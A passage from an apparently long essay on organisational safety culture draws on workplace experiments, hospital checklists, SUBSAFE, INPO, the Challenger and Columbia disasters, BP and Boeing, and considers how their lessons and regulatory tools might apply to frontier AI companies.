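Surveys can show that cultures differ, but we need an experiment to be confident that a programme changed one. *Improving Workplace Climate in Large Corporations* (Alan, Corekcioglu and Sutter, 2023) reports the most ambitious experiment, which involved over 3,000 headquarters staff at 20 companies in Turkey, in sectors such as energy, defence, finance and textiles. Ten companies chosen at random received a training programme immediately, while the other ten waited.

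The programme tried to get colleagues, especially managers and subordinates, to treat each other with more respect. Consultants ran five online sessions of about two hours, with role-play and drama exercises. Staff then spent eight weeks developing projects to improve relations in their own departments and presented them to top executives. In one project, colleagues swapped desks for a few hours and tried to do each other's jobs. Only about 40% of the participants at the treated companies attended, but the researchers included those who didn't in the comparison, which avoids mistaking volunteers' enthusiasm for an effect of the training.

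Alan and colleagues measured behaviour as well as opinions. In one game, two anonymous colleagues competed at a typing task for a prize of 150 lira, then worth about $20. Each player also received 50 lira and could spend it on destroying the other's correct answers, at 10 lira each. Staff at the trained companies spent 12% less on sabotage. Alan and colleagues also report that managers there were four percentage points less likely to quit and that workplace satisfaction was 0.27 standard deviations higher. Trust between colleagues did not improve significantly, and the managers themselves saw no improvement in the workplace.

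*Robustness Reproducibility of "Improving Workplace Climate in Large Corporations"* (Hallman, Johannesson and Kujansuu, 2024) reanalysed the data behind this apparently good evidence that a company can change its climate within a year. It reproduced the main published figures, but found that many employees had joined the study about a year after the first round of data collection, when the researchers had already assigned the companies to their groups. The table compares the published estimates with estimates that exclude these late joiners. The *p*-value in brackets is the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if the programme had no effect.

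| Outcome | Published estimate | Without late joiners |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of leaving the company | −0.022 (*p* = 0.03) | −0.014 (*p* = 0.32) |
| Index of prosocial behaviour | 0.097 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.024 (*p* = 0.36) |
| Index of workplace climate | 0.198 (*p* = 0.10) | 0.038 (*p* = 0.73) |

The smaller sample could explain the higher *p*-values, but the estimates also shrank. The effect on prosocial behaviour fell to a quarter of its published size, and the effect on climate fell to a fifth. The late joiners at the trained companies were also younger than those at the other companies, had fewer children and scored higher on a test of reading emotions. People already sympathetic to the programme may have been keener to sign up where it was offered.

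The reanalysis also has weaknesses. Hallman and colleagues did not have the raw data and were unsure what some variables meant. According to the original paper, late joiners made up 32% of the sample, but the reanalysis removed 47% of employees from the comparison of departures, so it may have excluded some people who belonged there. When the reanalysts kept the full sample and accounted only for who was a manager, the effects on departures and prosocial behaviour remained. Brodeur et al. (2026), writing in *Nature* about a large set of such reanalyses, warn that people who recheck a study can also selectively report the tests that fail.

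The programme may have helped, but the trial does not establish that it did. The 3,000 employees worked in only 20 companies, and because colleagues share managers and circumstances, they provide much less information than 3,000 unconnected people would. Even a clear success would have shown only an improvement in courtesy and support, which may make it easier for colleagues to report a problem or may make them reluctant to spoil the mood.

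### Infections and checklists in hospitals

In 2006 Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported on 103 intensive care units in Michigan that had tried to prevent infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. Staff followed a short list of precautions, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with a particular disinfectant. The programme also addressed culture by training teams in safety, showing them their own infection rates, and giving nurses the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step. Within 18 months the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 days of central-line use.

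The Michigan study had no comparison group, so it could not separate the programme's effect from other improvements at the time. England's "Matching Michigan" introduced a similar programme to more than 200 units in stages. Infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 catheter days. But Julian Bion and colleagues, who evaluated the programme in 2013, concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement in English hospitals, which were already under pressure to reduce infections. The English result does not prove that the Michigan programme failed, but it shows how easily an existing trend can be mistaken for the effect of a culture programme.

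Surgical checklists followed a similar course. A team using one pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues compared about 3,700 patients who had surgery before a checklist was introduced with about 4,000 who had it afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

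Ontario then told its hospitals to use checklists. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 of these hospitals in the three months before each adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and the complication rate barely changed. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent than the pilot hospitals, and three months may be too short for new habits to form. Another explanation is that the pilot hospitals had volunteered and received close support, while some surgical teams in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without having the conversation. The hospitals reported very high use of the checklist, but such reports don't show whether teams stopped to talk or only signed the form.

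At an AI company, copying a careful team's release checklist does not make another team careful, and a high completion rate is weak evidence that anyone thought carefully while filling it in.

### Honesty among bankers

In 2014 Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tested whether an industry's culture can make people behave worse. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and asked some about their work, to bring their professional identity to mind, and others about everyday life. All of them then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing which side would earn them about $20 per toss.

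Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but honest people should win about half their tosses. Participants who had thought about everyday life reported winning 51.6% of tosses, while those who had thought about banking reported winning 58.2%. The researchers concluded that the business culture of banking weakened honesty. If so, a firm's culture is not fixed by the people it employs, since the same sort of people behaved differently after a few questions.

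Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and in 2019 reported no significant increase in dishonesty. Cultures may differ between banks and countries. The original researchers replied that banks with something to hide might have refused to take part, leaving only the more honest ones in the new sample. Any study of culture inside AI companies would face the same difficulty, because researchers would need the companies' permission.

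### Culture as a tool

Some scholars think the idea of engineering a culture is mistaken. *Engineering Culture* (1992), by the anthropologist Gideon Kunda, describes a large American technology company whose managers tried to build a culture through a stream of workshops, speeches and slogans meant to make engineers identify with the company. Many engineers learned to perform the expected enthusiasm while joking about it among themselves, and some burned out under the pressure to commit. Such employees could give excellent answers on a climate survey, because their job included knowing which answers were expected.

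Kroll and colleagues make a related argument about AI under the heading "Culture is not an operating system". They take the comparison from the sociologist Susan Silbey, who complained in 2009 that engineers often treat culture as something to install. They argue that culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. It affects which actions seem possible and legitimate, but does not carry them out. For example, a junior pilot may feel entitled to overrule a captain, but whether the challenge succeeds depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a delay to avoid a crash.

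They also cite experiments on devil's advocates, people a group appoints to argue against its plans. The advocates had limited effect when they did not believe their own objections or when the rest of the group regarded the role as a formality. An AI company that appoints an official sceptic may therefore benefit less than it hopes, unless the sceptic has information, protection and some influence over the decision.

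Kroll and his co-authors disagree less with the people who run trials than it first appears. They accept that some team training can substantially improve safety when it helps people overcome hierarchy and rigid roles, as it did for the Michigan nurses. The nurses' managers changed who could stop a procedure. They did not install a new set of beliefs, though attitudes may have changed afterwards. Managers can deliberately change routines and authority in this way, and a trial can test whether infections or complications then fall.

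Trials are less suited to testing the deeper claim, because they last for months, while the assumptions that Schein describes form over years and people stop noticing them. Neither failure nor success settles whether a programme can change a culture, since a failed programme may have been too short or too weak, and people in a successful one may follow a new procedure only while someone is measuring it. The trials therefore don't refute Silbey's objection or the practical case for trying particular measures and checking the results.

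### Surveys inside AI companies

No frontier AI company appears to have published a safety climate survey of its staff. Some may run such surveys privately, and the EU Code of Practice treats staff surveys as one possible indicator of a healthy risk culture. But outsiders comparing the companies have to rely on published policies, leaks and testimony from former employees.

Outside auditors could fill part of the gap. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose letting independent experts read confidential records and interview staff. The experts would assess slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture at regular intervals, and monitor fast-changing systems continuously. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, notes that improving safety culture is already a main aim of safety audits in other industries. He also warns that such audits can turn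 into box-ticking and create a false sense of security, and that auditors often struggle to get evidence because they depend on the company's cooperation.

A published survey would be of little use if it gave only an average score. It should also give results by team, the level of agreement within each team, and the share of staff who replied. Without results by team, high scores from the sales department could hide alarm in the evaluation team. Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 employees respond, and 480 of them (80%) say that managers put safety first. The true figure for all employees would be 48% if the 400 who did not respond all disagreed, and 88% if they all agreed. The survey would also miss former employees, who may have left because of the culture.

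Managers should also hesitate to tie bonuses to the scores, because supervisors could then coach their teams on what to answer. Even if employees answer honestly, the scores may mislead a company about whether a reform has worked. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* describes a factory survey that researchers repeated a year into a safety programme, and cautions that the size of a change in climate scores need not match the change in behaviour.

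It would therefore help to measure what people do. There are too few frontier AI companies for a trial like the Turkish one, but a single company could introduce a reform to its teams in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting. It could also run drills, planting a known error in an evaluation and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can delay the launch. Staff would have to know that such drills happen, or they might feel tricked, but a team that expects them may be more alert than usual. Still, if nobody passed on a planted error for two weeks, the company would have found a delay that a survey could easily miss.

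## What did nuclear power, submarines, spaceflight and aviation achieve?

Planting an error can show how quickly warnings move through a company, but disasters are too rare for one company to measure whether faster warnings prevent them. Older hazardous industries have longer records. In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one airline passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, compared with one for every 350,000 between 1968 and 1977, when the risk was about 39 times as high. Better engines, cockpit warning systems, training and confidential reporting of mistakes all contributed, so the figure does not isolate the effect of good organisation. Two groups of scholars have long disagreed about how much good organisation can improve safety.

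### Normal accidents and high reliability

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light in the control room went out, but this showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other instruments indicated that the reactor held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Nobody had trained them for that combination of faults.

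In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Operators who face surprises need the freedom to improvise, but tightly coupled processes need strict central control, and Perrow thought no organisation could provide both.

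Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators started from the opposite end. They studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, including nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid. The computer scientist Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises the five habits that Karl Weick and two co-authors drew from this research:

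- Staff study every near miss, and treat a quiet spell as a sign that they may have stopped looking hard enough.
- They seek several interpretations of an odd event.
- A small group always keeps track of how the whole system is running.
- Teams practise improvising.
- Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and decisions fall to whoever has the relevant expertise.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) says that such organisations escape Perrow's dilemma by centralising goals and culture while leaving many decisions to people on the spot.

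It is hard to say what evidence would settle the dispute. Perrow did not specify how often normal accidents happen, so a long period without one does not refute him. High-reliability scholars can respond to any accident by saying that the organisation had already lost its good habits. Samir Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the theories by adding time as a factor. In Williams and Yampolskiy's summary of their account, people gradually depart from written procedures because shortcuts save effort and nothing goes wrong. Then an emergency requires close coordination that they can no longer manage. This is plausible, but it makes the theories even harder to test against each other, because each now explains a different stage of the same accident.

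A better test would hold the technology constant and vary the organisation. If La Porte and his colleagues are right, well-run plants should have far fewer serious accidents than badly run plants of the same design, and a plant's record should improve after a reorganisation even if its equipment stays the same. If Perrow is right, management should make little difference to accidents that arise from unforeseen interactions, and extra safety devices should sometimes cause such accidents. There are too few disasters for this comparison, so researchers would have to count near misses.

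For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched the records of the American nuclear weapons command, which had never accidentally set off a nuclear explosion, and found a worrying series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm there, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, though a high-reliability scholar could count it as a success that someone stopped the planes in time.

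### The Navy's submarines

On 10 April 1963 the USS Thresher, the first of a new class of American nuclear submarines, sank during a deep dive off New England with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction of the sinking. A pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

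This chain of failures resembles one of Perrow's accidents, but the Navy had also missed a clear warning. During the Thresher's last overhaul, inspectors had tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints, provided the work did not delay the ship. Of the joints tested, 14% were substandard. At that rate, the whole submarine would have had more than 400 bad joints.

Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to keep water out of submarines and get a flooded submarine back to the surface. It covers only the parts needed to do this. Fire, weapons and the reactor have their own safety programmes. Workers sign a record of each job on a covered part, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. If a record is missing, the Navy cannot certify the work, even if it was done well.

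Three separate offices have to agree before a submarine goes to sea. The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence. A technical authority controls the requirements and any exceptions to them. A safety office audits both headquarters and shipyards. Any of the three can stop certification until the others have resolved its concern. Every year, staff also listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing and are reminded that people were dying as it happened.

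Sullivan reported that the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one afterwards. That one, the USS Scorpion, sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard, and sources disagree about whether it counts against the SUBSAFE programme. Kroll and colleagues call it the only ship covered by SUBSAFE to be lost, after the Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to get it back into service. But Sullivan says the Scorpion was not certified, and so does *USS Thresher* (2023), an article from NAVSEA, the command that runs SUBSAFE. The Navy issues the certificates, so it is probably right. Both accounts can be true if SUBSAFE was meant to cover the whole fleet but had not yet reached the Scorpion.

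The Navy's account of the cause is less convincing. Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to one that SUBSAFE would not have prevented, while NAVSEA gives the cause as unknown. Either way, the Navy sent an uncertified submarine to sea five years after the Thresher was lost, so the programme did not at first protect everyone it could have.

The comparison of sixteen losses with one also overstates SUBSAFE's effect. Most of the sixteen submarines sank before 1946, when the technology was much cruder. Two more sank before the Thresher, the Cochino after a battery explosion and the Stickleback after a collision, and better pipe joints would not have prevented either loss. Sixty years without losing a certified submarine is still an impressive record, but it does not prove that such losses are extremely rare. If the Navy lost one every 20 years on average, it would have a 5% chance (e<sup>−3</sup>)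 of losing none in 60.

Better evidence comes from the mid-1980s, when SUBSAFE was failing. The Navy's auditors found faulty work, and a senior review group concluded that past success had made people complacent. Staff had begun to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. SUBSAFE's culture had decayed like others, but the audits detected the decay before anyone drowned, and the Navy strengthened the programme in response.

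### Peer review in nuclear power

The accident at Three Mile Island also had a precursor. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misjudged how much water the reactor held, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. The lesson from Davis-Besse had never reached them. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants.

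INPO's teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are not public, but the utilities' chief executives see them at a yearly meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer takes them into account. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees described how much executives disliked being embarrassed in front of their peers. They also had reason to care about other companies' plants, because another meltdown anywhere might have ended the industry.

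American reactors generated about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, and none has melted down since 1979. Output measures reliability, not safety, although a plant that keeps shutting down usually has faults. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the government also tightened its rules after the 1979 meltdown, and specialist companies began buying struggling plants in the 1990s.

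Peer pressure was not always enough on its own. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO depended on having a regulator in the background that could close a plant.

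INPO and government inspectors both visited the Davis-Besse nuclear plant for years without finding that leaking boric acid was corroding the reactor's lid. By the time workers discovered the damage in 2002, the acid had eaten through the thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The regulator had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let the owner wait until February 2002.

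### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. NASA had known since 1982 that a failed seal could destroy the shuttle, and gas had eroded the seals on several flights. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on launches after a bad case of erosion in 1985, then waived it for six flights in a row. The two highest levels of shuttle management did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

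On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) before the next morning's launch. They feared that cold rubber would move too slowly to seal the joint. In the first telephone conference, at 5.45 p.m., one NASA manager thought they were recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions that needed looking into, and decided not to inform the next level of management.

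The main conference began at 8.45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The evidence was inconclusive. Soot had got past a seal on a 75°F day too, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that under it the shuttle might not fly until April.

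Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes but stayed off for thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again, with a sketch and photographs of the soot, and gave up when they saw the managers were not listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

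At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended a launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Half an hour later Mulloy talked to the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, about the weather in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the O-rings. He regarded that question as settled at his own level. The Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven astronauts.

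Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening its engineers were instead trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they could not. NASA's managers were right that the data were weak, but under the usual rule weak data would have been a reason to wait. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the most senior managers would have launched if they had known all the facts. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the commission also found NASA had been downgrading its safety work while pressure grew for more flights.

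The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the longer process the normalisation of deviance. Each time a shuttle returned safely with a damaged seal, people became a little more used to the damage, until they regarded it as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this process can happen without deliberate wrongdoing. NASA's managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe and followed most of the procedures, so a campaign for more honesty or stricter compliance might have changed little.

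### Columbia, seventeen years later

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia 81.7 seconds after lift-off. Foam had come loose on earlier flights without disaster. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing taken in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. Investigators found that the engineers had again had to prove there was a danger. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing seven more astronauts.

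The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that investigators found a "broken safety culture", similar to the one behind Challenger, in which cost and schedule had taken priority over safety. The similarities do not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she largely wrote the chapter of the investigators' report that compares the two accidents, according to the NASA history *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

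That chapter, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause*, argues that NASA could not solve its problems by replacing people. The board wanted an independent technical authority with complete control over requirements and waivers, which would have prevented a project manager like Mulloy from waiving his own constraint. NAVSEA notes that the board named SUBSAFE as one of only three programmes that could serve as models for NASA. NASA had been studying SUBSAFE's better arrangement since August 2002 but had not yet adopted it when Columbia broke up. Navy staff were due to visit NASA's Houston centre the following week.

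SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* quotes the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, who wanted a process that would still work "when cost and schedule pressures have resumed". When shuttles returned to flight in 2005, the first one again shed a large piece of foam, and NASA paused flights for another redesign. The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without a fatal accident, but this is weak evidence of reform, because at the earlier rate of two shuttles lost in 113 flights, NASA had a 67% chance of completing another 22 safely.

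### BP and Boeing

In March 2005 a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overflowed with fuel, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. Some years earlier, BP had told the refinery to cut its fixed costs by a quarter. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken a low rate of personal injuries for evidence that its processes were safe. That rate reflects accidents such as trips and does not measure the risk of a tower overflowing.

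BP's new chief executive, Tony Hayward, promised to put safety first, and the company spent heavily on its refineries. But in 2009 the government proposed a record fine of $87 million because BP had not fixed hazards at Texas City. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Hours before the explosion, staff had misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed. Executives from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. BP had repeated the error that Baker's panel described, this time in drilling, which its refinery reforms had hardly touched.

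Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft's manual did not mention its automatic flight-control system. Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing had modified an old design to compete quickly with Airbus and spare airlines the cost of simulator training. Engineers gave the system increasing control of the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, and someone judged each change acceptable. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing cited the system's success in a military tanker, although the system worked differently in that aircraft. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose managers overruled some of their own engineers.

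After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. After more than 250 interviews, the panel reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other employees saw that culture very differently. Boeing had reorganised the unit that certifies aircraft for the FAA, but the unit's staff could still face retaliation for raising concerns.

Seven weeks before the report, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had refitted the panel without the four bolts meant to hold it in place, and Boeing could find no record of the work. Under SUBSAFE's rule about evidence, the missing record alone would have kept the aircraft on the ground.

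### Why some reforms lasted

The Navy's technical authority does not report to the manager who has to deliver the submarine on time. At Thiokol, Lund was expected to be both the engineer and the manager. Boeing's certifiers worked for Boeing, which wanted the certificate. Independence matters because people under pressure can sincerely change their minds, as Lund did, and engineers with no schedule to protect have less reason to change theirs.

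An independent office also needs money and good staff. The Columbia board linked the accident to NASA's budgets. Sullivan, in testimony that mostly praised SUBSAFE, warned Congress about staff cuts. The Navy had hired more than 1,000 engineers after 1998, but departures left a net gain of only 300, and he was not sure it could continue to supervise submarine work properly.

Outside inspection helped most when inspectors could impose consequences. The Navy's auditors could delay a submarine, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. The FAA had similar powers over Boeing, but after decades of cooperation it relied partly on trust in the company instead of its own checks.

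The memory of an accident fades unless somebody works to preserve it, but memory alone may not prevent another. NASA's staff still remembered Challenger's O-rings in 2003, yet they did not recognise the same pattern in the foam strikes on Columbia. The US Navy trains its people on both Challenger and the Thresher. It also requires records and signatures based on what it learned from the Thresher, and these work whether or not people still feel strongly about the accident.

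These comparisons rest on a few cases whose outcomes are already known. Investigators look for a bad culture after a disaster, while organisations with the same faults that happen to avoid disaster go unnoticed. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. The Navy also has advantages that a company cannot copy. It does not compete for customers, and many of its designers and senior managers go to sea on the submarines they have approved.

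### Would it work for AI?

Dietterich argued in 2018 that any organisation using AI for high-risk work must become a high-reliability organisation, and that society should not deploy AI where this is impossible. Police in South Wales had used face recognition at 15 public events. It correctly identified 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about nine in ten alerts were wrong. Staff with time to check each alert could perhaps handle that many false alarms safely, but a police officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, could not.

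He also suggested that AI systems should monitor their human colleagues for complacency and overconfidence, and be able to halt operations. This would help only if the AI were more reliable than the people it monitored. His argument is also more about organisations that use AI than about companies that train it, whose mistakes can spread to every user at once.

In October 2026, Akhil Bhardwaj applied the nuclear comparison to AI developers in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He calls the largest AI companies "hostages of one another" because one reckless firm can push the others to follow. He thinks government regulation remains essential, but that the companies could regulate themselves sooner, as the nuclear industry did. They may have the same selfish motive, which is to avoid a public backlash. According to Just Security, public support for nuclear power fell around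 the world after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, and Germany eventually closed all of its reactors. Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, reports that AI executives fear a similar backlash.

The motive may be weaker for AI companies than it looks. When utilities founded INPO, most had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing one another how they ran their reactors. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. INPO also had the backing of an insurer and a regulator. The voluntary accord that AI companies joined at the White House in September 2026 promises internal oversight and external audits, but Steinbock (2026) objects in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that it has no effective means of enforcement. Judging by Peach Bottom, such an accord would probably restrain companies that already care about their safety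 reputation but do little about one that ignores its peers.

AI also changes faster than reactors do. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes the safe operation of existing reactors to decades of trial and error, training, shared information and regulation. An AI company may replace its main model several times in the two years between INPO's visits to a plant. There have been few serious AI accidents to learn from, although the incidents of summer 2026 have begun to change that. Waiting for more accidents would be the kind of trial and error that David Robinson criticised at OpenAI.

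The biggest difficulty is that nobody has a settled theory of how AI systems fail. The Navy knew what a sound pipe joint was, so it could test 145 of them and estimate how many of the other 2,855 were bad. An evaluator who tries 145 dangerous requests on a model cannot make such an estimate, because the next user may phrase a request in a way nobody sampled. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* points out that nuclear engineers control each part of a plant separately, down to the concrete. Developers cannot divide a model into parts and certify each one.

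In Perrow's terms, AI models are certainly complex, since even their makers often cannot explain what they do. How tightly coupled they are depends on their use. A person can review a chatbot's draft before acting on it, but a group of agents working on live computer systems may do damage in seconds. A company could therefore reduce the risk of a normal accident by limiting what agents can access and making them wait for approval, even without understanding its model any better. These limits would also make the agents slower and less useful, so the company would face commercial pressure to avoid them.

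Barkett and colleagues think AI companies today face the pressures that preceded the older disasters. They acknowledge that their evidence, such as repeated changes to safety policies, could also mean that the companies are learning. They propose checking whether the changes follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest drift. Anthropic's decision to stop promising a unilateral pause looks more like drift on this test, because its stated reason was what rivals would do, but one revision is too little evidence to judge by.

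An AI company could adopt some of the Navy's practices without a theory of how its models fail. It could give its head of safety a budget and a reporting line separate from the product managers', refuse to release a model if its test records are incomplete, and require the people who want a launch to show that it is safe. Those rules would have helped Boisjoly, who had a photograph of soot but no equation. But a SUBSAFE certificate also means that a submarine meets requirements that engineers have good reason to trust. Three independent officials at an AI company could refuse to sign until they were satisfied, but they would have much less evidence for deciding what should satisfy them.

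## Can regulators require a good culture?

SUBSAFE and INPO were both created after disasters. A government that does not want to wait for an AI disaster has to make companies act earlier. It can order a company to appoint a safety officer, but it cannot make the staff take that officer seriously. Lawmakers in other fields have tried to address this problem with measures ranging from published advice to criminal conviction.

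### Advice, discounts and criminal guilt

The mildest technique is for a regulator to tell companies what a good culture looks like. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) states the American regulator's "expectation" that people and organisations doing regulated work will establish and maintain a positive safety culture. The Day's *NRC issues safety culture policy* lists the nine traits the regulator hopes to see, including a questioning attitude, personal accountability and an environment for raising concerns. But a policy statement is not a regulation, so the regulator cannot fine a plant for lacking a questioning attitude.

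Regulators can address culture indirectly. In 2006, after the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the US nuclear regulator changed its inspections so that inspectors who find a technical fault also consider whether a weakness in the plant's culture contributed to it. If a plant's record gets bad enough, the regulator can ask for an independent assessment of its safety culture. This works because nuclear plants must meet many technical requirements, and each breach gives inspectors a reason to ask about culture. AI companies have far fewer such requirements, so a regulator using this approach would have fewer occasions to examine their culture.

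American criminal law instead offers smaller fines to companies that police themselves. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022) describes its guidelines for sentencing organisations as a "carrot and stick" approach. Since November 2004, section 8B2.1 of the guidelines has required a company seeking the reduction to promote "an organizational culture that encourages ethical conduct" and to exercise due diligence against crime (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program*, 2013). A convicted company can still qualify, because failing to prevent one offence does not necessarily make its compliance programme ineffective.

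The discount can be large. A court multiplies a base fine by a range that depends on a culpability score. The score starts at five points, and an effective programme removes three. With a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments, the fine range falls from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

Yet the Sentencing Commission's review of the guidelines' first 30 years found only 11 such reductions among 4,946 convicted organisations. Most of the others were small and had no compliance programme. Prosecutors also consider a company's programme when they decide whether to charge it, so the companies with the best programmes may never reach sentencing. The guideline may therefore influence many more companies than the 11. However, it does nothing about reckless decisions that are legal, and many dangerous decisions in AI development might be legal.

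Australia goes further and lets prosecutors use a company's culture to help prove its guilt. Many offences require intention, knowledge or recklessness, which are hard to attribute to a company when no single executive had them. Under Division 12 of the federal Criminal Code, a prosecutor can do so by proving that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance", or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, either across the company or in the part where the offence happened. A court can also consider whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably believed that a senior manager would have allowed it.

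This definition covers practice as well as policy. If a laboratory's manual forbade engineers to disable monitoring, but everyone knew that managers let them do it before a deadline, the manual would not protect the company. The provisions have applied generally since 2001, but the Australian Law Reform Commission found in 2020 that prosecutors had rarely used them. Parliament had excluded them from much of financial-services law, and it is difficult to prove an attitude beyond reasonable doubt. They also apply only after somebody has committed an offence, when irreversible harm may already have been done.

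### Supervisors in the boardroom

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, hired organisational psychologists. Since about 2011 its supervisors have examined behaviour and culture at banks, insurers and pension funds without waiting for an offence. The central bank did not need a separate law about culture, because Dutch law already required these firms to run their business soundly and ethically.

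An examination might focus on how a board makes large decisions. The supervisors read the minutes, survey and interview the people involved, sit in on a meeting, and then compare the sources. For example, a chair may describe a lively debate, while the minutes record no objections and the other directors wait for the chair's opinion before giving theirs. The supervisors present such patterns to the board and press it to change them.

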